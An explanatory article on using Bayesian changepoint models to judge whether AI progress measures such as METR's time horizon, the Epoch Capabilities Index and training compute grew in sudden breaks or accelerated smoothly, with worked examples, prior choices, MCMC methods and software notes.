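# Sudden breaks or smooth acceleration: Bayesian changepoint models of AI trends

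## The dispute and the terms it uses

A Bayesian changepoint model is a statistical model of a series whose behaviour may change abruptly at unknown dates, which the analyst estimates. Such models bear on a dispute about the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute starts from the finding that estimated growth is faster when the data start at a later date. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, fitted exponential growth to the length of software task that leading models complete. The doubling time (the time the length takes to double) was 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth at a constant rate would give roughly the same doubling time from every start date.

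A sudden change of speed would produce this pattern, and so would a gradual one. Suppose a quantity doubles once a year for four years and then, overnight, starts to double three times a year. After six years it has doubled ten times. Suppose another quantity also doubles ten times in six years, but picks up a little speed every day (after t years it has doubled 2t/3 + t²/6 times). Here is the average doubling time of each, from various start dates to the end of year six:

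| Counting from | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| the beginning | 7.2 months | 7.2 months |
| the end of year 2 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| the end of year 4 | 4.0 months | 5.1 months |
| the end of year 5 | 4.0 months | 4.8 months |

The columns differ only in the last two years. After a sudden change, the doubling time stays at its new value, while under gradual acceleration it keeps falling. In a real series, those two years may include only a handful of models, each with a wide margin of error.

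### Straight segments or a curve

Q(t) is the quantity at time t. Exponential growth means that log Q(t) = a + bt, where b is the growth rate. The doubling time is always 0.69/b, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest formula for it adds a squared term to the formula for exponential growth: log Q(t) = a + bt + ct², with c greater than zero. The growth rate at time t is b + 2ct, which rises forever, though Q stays finite at every date.

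Hyperbolic growth is more drastic. With log Q(t) = a + b/(t₀ − t), the quantity reaches infinity at the date t₀, and the growth rate quadruples each time the time left before t₀ halves. Economists often use the name for a milder curve, in which Q itself, not its logarithm, is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. All three formulas are among the eight candidate curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

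Unlike most quantities, the length of task that a model can complete could arguably be infinite. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the subject, that an AI able to do every task human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite score by definition. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend on that measure must be faster than exponential.

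On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so exponential growth is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Superexponential growth curves upward even on this plot. The dispute is over whether the plotted points lie along a few straight segments or along a curve.

A break is a sudden change in a trend, and its date is the changepoint. A kink is a break that changes only the slope, so the line bends but stays connected. A jump is a break that changes the level, leaving a gap in the line. The two can happen together. A regime is a period between breaks in which growth follows one exponential, and a piecewise-exponential model consists of successive regimes.

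A jump alone can also make growth look faster. Fits that begin shortly before the jump are too steep, while fits that begin after it return to the old rate. The two forms lead to very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues give an example starting from o1, an OpenAI model that could do tasks of about 39 minutes. At the past doubling time of 218 days, reaching tasks of a working month (167 hours) would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving the starting level would delay that date by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time instead would delay it by 4.8 years.

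The two shapes are harder to distinguish than the plot suggests. A chain of enough short segments can approximate any curve, so the claim that growth came in regimes is informative only if the regimes are few. The quadratic curve flattens into a straight line as c approaches zero, so no finite amount of data can rule out a very slight bend.

### What the series measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures an input to AI rather than capability, and records of it go back decades further than any capability score. According to Kwa and colleagues, the training compute of leading language models grew by a factor of at least 10,000 between GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and early 2025. They also cite two earlier estimates of how quickly training compute doubled. Dario Amodei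 and Danny Hernandez estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated six to ten months and found that growth sped up around 2010. The difference suggests that the choice of models and years can change the estimate considerably.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on software tasks, which range from a three-second question (which of four files is a shell script?) to an eight-hour job of speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits the formula

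p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls off with length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. GPT-2 came out at two seconds. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, came out at 320 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

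That interval is very wide, but the slope of the trend is more certain than any single point on it. If the tasks happen to be hard, every model does worse, which shifts the whole line but barely changes its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks can affect the slope more. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two fits also used somewhat different sets of models.

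A deeper problem with the axis is that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that they were, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten. If a line of models improved at a perfectly steady pace, its horizon would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Whether the METR series looks straight thus depends partly on the scale used to plot it.

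The third measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Analysts usually fit the trend to the frontier series, the models that beat every earlier release, and for the ECI they fit the score itself rather than its logarithm.

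The reason is that such ability scores are already comparable to the logarithm of a time horizon. For a sister index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. θ has the same place in this formula as log h has in METR's. The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line over long stretches, so a straight line on it is the counterpart of exponential growth in training compute or the time horizon. Its growth is measured in points per year rather than by a doubling time, and acceleration means that this rate increases.

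Epoch AI's data from September 2026 show the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) advancing by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among other models. A reasoning model is one trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first that the company released widely. If the trend for reasoning models continues, the index would reach about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. The trend before 2024 is much less reliable, and Epoch AI urges caution with ECI values from before 2023, which makes it hard to compare the new pace with the old one.

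### How to weigh one model against another

A straight line is a special case of a kinked line, with zero change in slope, and of a quadratic curve, with a squared term of zero. The kinked line and the quadratic therefore always fit the data at least as well as the straight line, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend bends. Any comparison has to account for their extra parameters.

Bayesian statistics allows for a model's flexibility by averaging. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim, or to a value such as the date of a break, before looking at the data, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The unknowns in a break model include when the break came and how steep the line was on each side. Each possible setting of these unknowns gives the observed data some probability, and the model's marginal likelihood is the average of those probabilities, weighted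 by the prior. A very flexible model spreads its prior over many settings that fit the data badly, which lowers its marginal likelihood.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. Suppose someone gives a break a 20% probability, or odds of 4 to 1 against. If the data are six times as probable under the break model as under its rival, the Bayes factor is 6, and the odds become 6 to 4 in favour of a break, a probability of 60%. With the same data, someone who started at even odds would end at 6 to 1 in favour, or 86%.

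The meaning of that ratio depends on which model the break was compared with. If it was a single exponential, a factor of 6 is evidence that growth sped up somehow, but it gives no reason to prefer a break to a smooth bend, because the comparison didn't include a smooth bend.

Two shortcuts avoid the averaging. Both start from L, the highest probability that a model can give the data at its best setting, and add a penalty for k, the number of values that the analyst had to fit:

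AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of data points, and a lower score is better. The penalty can be large for a short series. METR's original series had 12 frontier models, and a kink adds two values to a straight line, its date and the change of slope. By BIC, the kinked line beats the best single line only if it makes the data more than 12 times as probable. A quadratic curve adds one value, so its threshold is about 3.5 times. By AIC the thresholds are about 7.4 and 2.7, so the two scores can favor different fits to the same data.

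A difference in BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor, so a gap of 3.6 corresponds to a factor of about 6. The approximation is meant for large samples, and 12 is small. A fully Bayesian changepoint model computes the average directly and also returns a range of plausible dates for the break. Kwa and colleagues did not fit one. They thought the trend since 2024 looked faster but could not tell whether this was noise, and they recommended changepoint analysis if the gap persisted.

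### Three readings, and what they imply

One view is that AI growth is exponential within each regime and has changed speed at a few dates, about 2010 for training compute and 2024 for capability. Another is that growth follows a single smooth curve whose doubling time has been shrinking throughout. On this view, any break date is an artefact of fitting straight lines to the curve. Sceptics of both views argue that the data series are too short, too noisy and too dependent on how researchers built the measures to establish either.

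The choice may hardly matter for the next year or two. In the two years after year six, the two imaginary quantities from the start of this section each grow 64-fold. By year twelve, though, the one that accelerates gradually is 16 times as large as the one that changed speed once, and the gap keeps widening.

The start date chosen for the trend affects even near-term forecasts. Kwa and colleagues estimate that AI will reach a one-month time horizon around mid-2029 if the whole trend since 2019 continues. If the pace of 2024 and 2025 continues instead, half the probability falls between late 2026 and the end of 2027. An analyst who believes the trend broke in 2024 has a reason to drop the older data and use the faster trend. One who believes progress is accelerating smoothly will expect even the faster trend to be too slow in the long run.

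Another concern with breaks is that a trend that has changed speed before may do so again, in either direction. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, estimates that scores on the company's own version of the ECI have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Someone who believes in sudden breaks would have to count this as another one, little more than a year after the last, while smooth acceleration would predict a further speedup anyway.

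## How a Bayesian changepoint model fits a growth trend

On a logarithmic scale, the simplest changepoint model of growth is a straight line that bends once. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the quantity, so that y goes up by 1 whenever the quantity doubles. The model is

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + noise

where t is time in years and τ (tau) is the changepoint. The term max(0, t − τ) is zero before τ and then counts the years since. The line therefore climbs by b doublings a year before the changepoint and by b + d afterwards. If b and d both equal 1, the doubling time drops from twelve months to six. The two segments meet at τ because the extra term starts from zero, so the break is a kink.

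A jump needs one more term:

y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + j·step(t − τ) + noise

The step function is 0 before τ and 1 from then on, so the quantity gains j doublings at τ. With d = 0, the result is two parallel lines j doublings apart. With both d and j free, fitting the model amounts to fitting one line to the points before τ and a separate line to the points after it.

The noise is the gap between each data point and the line. Analysts usually assume that it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the noise in one point is unrelated to the noise in the next. Because y is measured in doublings, s is too. An s of 0.3 means that a typical point is off by a factor of about 1.23 (2 to the power 0.3).

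### Choosing the priors

The kink model has five unknowns (a, b, d, τ and s), and each needs a prior. A common prior for the date makes every candidate equally likely. The introductory tutorial for PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian modelling, does this with yearly counts of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, a standard test series for changepoint methods. Its model is simpler than a growth trend, with one average rate of disasters before the switch and another after it. A kink model has to exclude the first and last dates, because a bend at either would leave one of the two segments empty.

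A break can also fall between two observations. A prior on a continuous break date requires the prior's cumulative distribution function, according to *From the Stan users list* (2016), a post on a statistics blog. The analyst uses this function to calculate the probability that the break falls in each gap.

The prior on d matters most for deciding whether a break happened at all. A normal prior centred on zero makes a slowdown as likely as a speedup, and its standard deviation, v, sets how large a change the analyst finds plausible. With v = 1, a change of more than 2 doublings a year in either direction has a prior probability of about 5%. An analyst can check such a choice by simulating data from the prior before fitting the model. PyMC's tutorial does this for a model of children's test scores, where simulated scores in the thousands would show that something was wrong. With v = 100,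 which an analyst might choose in order to seem neutral, a typical speedup would multiply the yearly growth factor by something like 10³⁰.

The noise scale s also needs a sensible prior. A flexible model may pass through every point in a short series, and if s can shrink to zero, the probability density the model assigns to the data then grows without limit. A prior based on outside information about measurement error prevents this. For the time horizon, METR's confidence intervals provide some of that information.

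### Finding the date

Suppose a quantity doubles once a year for two years and then twice a year for three. Its base-2 logarithms at years 0 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. An analyst has only these six numbers and wants to estimate when the growth rate changed.

For any one candidate date, max(0, t − τ) is just a list of known numbers. For τ = 1 the list is 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Ordinary least squares then finds the best a, b and d, and the fit leaves a residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the total of the squared distances between the points and the fitted line. With normal noise of known size, the probability of the data under that fit is proportional to

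exp(−RSS / 2s²).

If all candidate dates have the same prior probability, the posterior probability of a date is the value of this expression for that date divided by the sum of the values for all candidate dates. If the priors differ, the analyst first multiplies each value by the prior for that date.

| Date of kink | Doublings a year before | Doublings a year after | RSS | Probability, noise 0.3 | Probability, noise 0.54 |
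|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| year 1 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.400 | 8% | 21% |
| year 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 77% | 42% |
| year 3 | 1.32 | 2.16 | 0.316 | 13% | 24% |
| year 4 | 1.50 | 2.40 | 0.700 | 2% | 13% |

With noise of 0.3, the kink at year 1 has a weight of exp(−0.400/0.18), or about 0.11. The kink at year 2 fits exactly, so its weight is 1. All four weights add up to 1.30, so the kink at year 2 has 1/1.30, or 77%, of the total weight.

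METR's confidence interval for GPT-4 implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies the same amount, since it spans 2.1 doublings and a 95% interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide. With that much noise, the changepoint model gives the true date of the break a probability below one half, even when the points lie exactly on the kinked line. Some of METR's measurement error shifts the whole line without hiding a bend, so 0.54 may overstate the noise that makes the break hard to date. But AI models also scatter around the trend for reasons other than measurement error, which adds noise.

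The estimated slopes depend on the date of the break. A later break goes with faster growth afterward, from 1.80 doublings a year if the break came at year 1 to 2.40 if it came at year 4. An analyst who is unsure of the date is therefore also unsure of the current growth rate, and reporting only the growth rate for the single best date understates that uncertainty.

These percentages are also based on the assumption that a break happened, so they add up to 100% whatever the data look like. If the six points lay exactly on a straight line, each date would get 25%. If they lay exactly on a quadratic curve with the curvature that best fits the example, years 2 and 3 would get 40% each, even though that curve has no break. A posterior for the date that peaks in the middle of a series is therefore not evidence of a sudden change. Finding such evidence requires comparing the kinked trend with other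 shapes.

### Comparing the kink with a line and a curve

A straight line fitted to the six points has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 1.086, and a quadratic has an RSS of 0.121. The quadratic is within 0.26 doublings of every point. A line with a jump but no change of slope fits less well than the quadratic. The best upward jump comes between years 3 and 4 and gives an RSS of 0.523.

At a noise level of 0.3, the data are about 416 times as probable under the kink at year 2 as under the line (exp(1.086/0.18)), but only twice as probable under the kink as under the quadratic. So even flawless data from a real break, with a fairly small error, are strong evidence that growth sped up but almost no evidence that the change was sudden.

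These ratios overstate the support for the kink, because they use its best date and best slopes, which the analyst found by looking at the data. A full Bayesian comparison would average over the slopes and the date, weighted by their priors. If we average over only the date, using the mean of the four weights in the example (0.33), the ratio favoring the kink over the line falls to about 135 to 1, and the quadratic is now favored over the kink by 1.6 to 1.

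For the change in slope, the average has an exact formula when the prior is normal. With flat priors on a and b, which all the models share, the Bayes factor for a kink at date τ against the line is

B(τ) = (1 + v²R/s²)^(−1/2) × exp[ (RSS of line − RSS of kink)/2s² × v²R/(s² + v²R) ].

R measures how much of the term max(0, t − τ) a straight line cannot fit. It is 1.086 for a kink at year 2 or 3 but 0.476 for a kink at year 1 or 4, so a break near either end of a series has to be larger to be detected. The exponential increases as the fit improves. The factor in front is the penalty for choosing d from a wide range, and this penalty increases with v.

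With v = 1 and noise of 0.3, the average of B(τ) over the four dates is 25. The probabilities of the dates barely change, to 10%, 73%, 14% and 2%. A comparable prior for the quadratic gives its squared term a standard deviation of 0.1, which lets the growth rate change by about 1 doubling a year over the five years. The quadratic's Bayes factor against the line is 33.

| What the comparison averages over | Kink against line | Kink against quadratic |
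|---|---|---|
| nothing (best fits only) | 416 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| the date | 135 to 1 | 1 to 1.6 |
| the date and the change of slope | 25 to 1 | 1 to 1.3 |

The quadratic's small lead is no reason to believe in it, since a slightly different prior could reverse the order. The kink's lead over the line also depends on the prior. On the same data, the odds favor the kink by only 4 to 1 with v = 10, and favor the line by 2.4 to 1 with v = 100. Green (1995), in *Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination*, warned that in the extreme case, for a related model, a prior so flat that it has no finite total would put all the posterior probability on the simplest model, whatever the data.

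Analysts who use a penalised score such as BIC still make this choice implicitly. *Linking Frequentist and Bayesian Change-Point Methods* (Ardia, Dufays and Ordás Criado, 2023) showed that the two-stage minimum description length criterion, a widely used score for linear changepoint models, corresponds to the marginal likelihood of a Bayesian model. Anyone who uses that criterion in effect adopts the model's prior, which they might not have chosen themselves.

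### Why an uncertain break looks gradual

The best single summary of a trend whose break date is uncertain is usually an average of all the kinked lines, weighted by the probability of each date. That average has no sharp corner. In the six-point example, some of the lines have already bent by year 1 and others go on straight until year 4, so the average picks up speed in stages. This table gives the doublings in each year:

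| Period | Kink at year 2 | Average of kinks, noise 0.3 | Average of kinks, noise 0.54 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| year 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| year 1 to 2 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| year 2 to 3 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| year 3 to 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| year 4 to 5 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.05 | 2.27 |

At the higher noise, the average closely resembles the quadratic until the last year, although every line being averaged has one sudden break. A rounded curve on a chart of fitted values can therefore reflect either a gradual change or a sudden one whose date is uncertain. A reader would need to see the individual lines or the posterior for the date to tell which.

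A different model treats the transition itself as gradual. It replaces the corner with a smooth bend of width w:

y = a + b·t + d·w·log(1 + exp((t − τ)/w)) + noise

Here log is the natural logarithm. Well before τ the new term is almost zero, and well after τ it is almost d·(t − τ), as in the kink model. In between, the growth rate rises from b to b + d along an S-shaped curve and is halfway there at τ. The rate takes about 4.4w years to go from 10% to 90% of the increase. As w goes to 0, the model approaches the kink model.

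At the other extreme, when w is much longer than the series, the data cover only the middle of the bend. There the new term is close to

d·(0.69w + (t − τ)/2 + (t − τ)²/8w),

which is a quadratic with a squared term of d/8w. If d grows in step with w, the model turns into the quadratic curve. A single family thus runs from a sudden break to steady acceleration, and the analyst can ask how wide the transition was instead of choosing between two rival shapes.

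A short series will often give only a vague answer about how sudden a change was. If the kink at year 2 is rounded with w = 0.2, most of the change takes about eleven months. The curve then passes 0.14 doublings above the point at year 2, which is less than half of the noise, and the fit to the other points barely changes. The data are at most 1.1 times as probable under the sudden break as under the rounded one. Only observations close to the bend can distinguish the two, and the more sudden the alternatives, the closer together those observations must be.

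### More than one break

The one-break model extends easily on paper. Each further break adds its own date and change of slope:

y = a + b·t + d₁·max(0, t − τ₁) + d₂·max(0, t − τ₂) + … + noise

The number of ways to place the breaks grows quickly, though. A series of 12 points, the length of METR's original frontier series, has ten interior points where a break could fall, which gives 10 possible placements for one break, 45 for two and 120 for three. Longer series soon have too many placements to list, so most methods rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC algorithm moves randomly among possible settings of the unknowns, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of steps that place a break at a given date estimates the probability of a break at that date.

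*Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems* (Carlin, Gelfand and Smith, 1992) applied the Gibbs sampler, a form of MCMC that avoids difficult integrals, to changing regression lines among other problems. A Gibbs sampler draws one unknown, or one group of them, at a time while holding the rest fixed. For a growth trend, it could calculate the probability of each break date given the current slopes, draw a date from those probabilities, draw new slopes given that date, and repeat thousands of times. In a case like the six-point example, it would move slowly between dates, because a date that fits the current slopes is likely to be close to the current date.

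With several breaks, the dates also have to stay in order. *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) keeps them in order with a hidden variable that numbers the regimes. At each observation, the number either stays the same or goes up by one, so the series can never return to an earlier regime. The analyst fits the model with one regime, then two, then three, and compares the fits using Bayes factors, which Chib's method also provides.

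#### When the number of breaks is unknown

Another approach treats the number of breaks as unknown. Barry and Hartigan proposed a model of this kind in 1993, and *bcp* (Erdman and Emerson, 2007) describes it and software for fitting it. The model assumes that each position in the series has the same small probability p of being a changepoint, independently of the others. With ten possible positions and p = 0.1, the analyst expects one break on average but allows for none or several. The algorithm goes through the positions one by one and randomly draws whether each is a changepoint, given the data and the current draws for the other positions. It returns the probability of a change at every position, so an uncertain break appears as low probabilities spread over neighboring positions rather than as a single date.

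In Erdman and Emerson's simulations, this method recovered the true levels more accurately than two non-Bayesian methods in most of 20 test patterns, especially those with short segments or outliers. On 103 quarterly values of the US real interest rate between 1961 and 1986, it detected changes in 1972, 1979 and 1981 and found weaker evidence of one in 1982. One of the non-Bayesian algorithms gave similar dates when it allowed segments as short as two quarters. Bai and Perron, who invented that algorithm, had required at least 15 quarters per segment, and their published dates were 1966, 1972 and 1980. Settings like this minimum length would probably affect the results even more in a series with only a dozen points.

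Barry and Hartigan's model assumes that the series has a constant average between breaks. Applied to a growth trend, it would approximate the steady rise with a series of steps and find breaks that aren't there. *Multiple change-point analysis for linear regression models* (Loschi, Pontel and Cruz, 2010) extends the method to fit a line in each segment, as a growth trend requires.

Green solved the more general problem of moving an MCMC algorithm between models with different numbers of unknowns. His reversible jump method proposes adding or removing a break, and each move needs an exact opposite. Suppose a segment grows by 1.5 doublings a year. To split it, the algorithm could draw a random number u and give the two new segments growth rates of 1.5 + u and 1.5 − u. The opposite move merges two segments and averages their rates. The algorithm accepts each proposal with a probability chosen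 so that, in the long run, the fraction of time it spends at each number of breaks matches that number's posterior probability.

The method also needs a prior on where the breaks fall. Green found that scattering them uniformly works poorly because it produces many very short segments, some with no data in them. A growth trend could then shoot up and come back down between two model releases without conflicting with any data point. To space the breaks out, Green drew 2k + 1 random positions for k breaks and kept only every second one.

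The blog post on the Stan users list quotes a more basic objection, that any time series "has a change point at every time." On that view, growth rates always drift a little, and counting breaks is the wrong approach. An analyst who agrees can let the slope change at every step and estimate the typical size of these changes. A few large changes among many tiny ones would look like breaks, and a long run of small changes in the same direction would look like smooth acceleration.

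#### Watching for a break as data arrive

All these methods analyze a complete series in retrospect. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead presents an algorithm that estimates, after each new observation, how long the current regime has lasted. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible value of this duration, which the paper calls the run length.

Between one observation and the next, the run either grows by one or ends. The probability that it ends is the hazard, H. If breaks are equally likely at any time, H is constant at 1/λ, where λ is the average length of a regime. With one observation a year and λ = 10, H is 10%. This is the break rate, the assumed probability per year that a new break occurs.

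When a new point arrives, the algorithm checks how well each possible run length predicted it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new regime starts with this point and a 90% chance that the old trend continues. The point lies well above the old trend, so its probability density under that trend is only 0.02. A new regime could start almost anywhere, so its predictions are spread widely, but the density at this point is still 0.1. Multiplying each chance by its density gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 for a new regime and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the old trend, so the probability of a new regime rises from 10% to 36%. The next few points will either confirm the break or make this one look like noise.

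The forecast for the next observation is an average over all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. Adams and MacKay tried the algorithm on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, with λ = 250, which implies about 16 expected breaks. The forecasts became more uncertain right after each break, because the algorithm had only a few relevant data points. An analyst who concludes that AI progress has just changed speed also has few relevant data points to forecast from.

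Adams and MacKay assumed that the parameters before and after a break are independent. For a growth trend, this means that the new line can start at any level, so the break may include a jump, and the old growth rate provides no information about the new one. Their examples also had no trend between breaks. *Bagel* (2026) covers online detection for linear models, which a growth trend requires.

### How software handles the date

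Analysts now usually describe the model in a programming language such as Stan and let the software fit it, rather than write their own samplers. Stan relies on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient of the log posterior, the direction in which it rises most steeply, to take long steps towards plausible values. This requires parameters that can change by tiny amounts, as a slope can. A changepoint date that must be year 1, 2, 3 or 4 can't, so it has no gradient.

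The solution, which Stan's *Latent Discrete Parameters* explains with the coal-mining series, is to remove the date from the list of unknowns by summing over it:

p(y | a, b, d, s) = Σ P(τ) · p(y | a, b, d, s, τ), summed over all candidate dates τ.

For the six-point example, the sum has four terms. It depends only on continuous unknowns, so the sampler can work with it. The probabilities may be too small for a computer to represent, so the program stores their logarithms and uses a function called log_sum_exp to compute the logarithm of the sum.

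The analyst can still recover the date of the break. For every draw of the slopes and noise, the terms of the sum give the relative probability of each date, as in the table for the six-point example. Averaging them over all the draws gives the posterior for the date. This is more precise than drawing a date at random each time, because every draw contributes information about every date, including very unlikely ones. For the coal data, the average date of the break is about 1891.

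To sum over the possible break dates in the coal model, a direct program loops over every year for every candidate date. A version that keeps running totals is about 20 times faster, according to Stan's documentation. Running totals work when a point's probability depends only on which side of the break it lies. In a kink model, the probability also depends on how long ago the break was, so running totals no longer suffice, but the direct program is still quick with a dozen points. Each additional break multiplies the computing time by roughly the length of the series, though *Differentiable Algorithm for Marginalising Changepoints* describes a method whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of breaks times the number of time steps.

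PyMC can sample a discrete break date directly. It updates the date with the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a new value at random and then accepts or rejects it. For the continuous parameters, it uses the gradient-based No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS). In PyMC's coal-mining example, the break could plausibly fall anywhere in a span of about ten years, with most of the probability within five. The distribution is jagged because the fit changes abruptly from one candidate year to the next, so more draws wouldn't smooth it.

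Alternating between two samplers can fail badly in more complicated models. The personal blog post *Nonparametric changepoint model in PyMC*, by ckrapu, reported 9,872 divergences from two chains of 8,000 draws each. A divergence is a step at which the gradient-based sampler fails to follow the shape of the posterior, and so many of them make the results unreliable. Summing out the date is safer here too. PyMC's add-on *MarginalModel* does this automatically for discrete variables with finitely many values and can recover their probabilities afterwards, as the notebook *marginalizing models* demonstrates.

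NumPyro, another Python library, sums out such variables by default when the sum is manageable, then runs NUTS on the rest. NumPyro's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo (MCMC)* also lists two samplers, DiscreteHMCGibbs and MixedHMC, for models with both discrete and continuous unknowns.

For a single kink, an analyst can avoid the problem by letting the date be any real number. Moving a kink by a day changes the fitted line only slightly, so the probability of the data varies continuously with the date and the sampler can usually follow it. The smooth-transition model is even easier to sample because it has no corner. Letting the date be any real number doesn't solve the problem for a jump. Moving a jump within the gap between two observations leaves the probability of the data unchanged, while moving it past an observation changes the fit abruptly, so the sampler can't use the gradient to choose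 which way to move the date.

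## The case for a break in training compute around 2010

The argument for a break in training compute began with *AI and compute* (2018), in which OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In their data, compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition network built at the University of Toronto, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. Had it doubled about every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip does under Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

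OpenAI's original series had about 15 systems, none older than 2012, so it couldn't show that anything changed that year. A year after publishing it, OpenAI added ten older systems, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. Compute had doubled about every two years among these older systems, and OpenAI concluded that there had been two eras, divided at 2012. It read the division off the chart without estimating the date, and 2012 is also the year its original data began.

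Compute didn't keep doubling every 3.4 months. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept growing at that pace, GPT-3 would have taken more than 500 times as much.

### Three eras from 123 systems

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) made the claim most fully in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to early 2022. Each had to learn from data, report experiments, advance the state of the art and have some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product.

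Developers often don't publish their training compute, so Sevilla and colleagues estimated it in one of two ways, both taken from OpenAI. One is to multiply the number of arithmetic operations per training example by the number of examples. The other is to multiply the speed of the chips by their running time and by the fraction of that speed they probably achieved. For AlexNet, OpenAI got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the first method and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ by the second. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two. To get 95% intervals, they refitted each trend to 1,000 random resamples of the systems, multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2.

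They fitted separate exponentials before and after a chosen date, and tried both 2010 and 2012:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 1952 to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 |

The growth rate of training compute rose by a factor of between three and four with every break date tested, and the intervals for the rates before and after the break are far apart. Training compute therefore did not follow a single exponential from 1952 to 2022.

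Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They preferred it to 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, which many people treat as the start of deep learning. By the mid-2000s, researchers were already training networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that do many calculations in parallel. By 2010 some had built networks about as deep as AlexNet, and speech-recognition researchers turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in the data at the transition, and did not fit a model with the date as an unknown.

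The paper's fitted lines give some evidence about the date. The later line starts at about five times the level where the earlier one ends if the split is at 2010, and about thirty times if it is at 2012. With either split, extending the later line backwards until it meets the earlier one puts the bend around 2008 or 2009. The paper rounds the ends of its lines to one significant figure, so this estimate could be off by a year or so. Still, if the growth rate changed without a jump in compute, 2010 fits better than 2012.

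#### The large models of 2015 and after

The third era began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program to beat a professional. Sevilla and colleagues argued that very large models from big companies formed a separate trend from then on. Their training compute started 100 to 1,000 times above the main trend but doubled only about every 10 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1). Compute for the remaining models kept growing at a similar rate, doubling every 5.3 months up to 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards.

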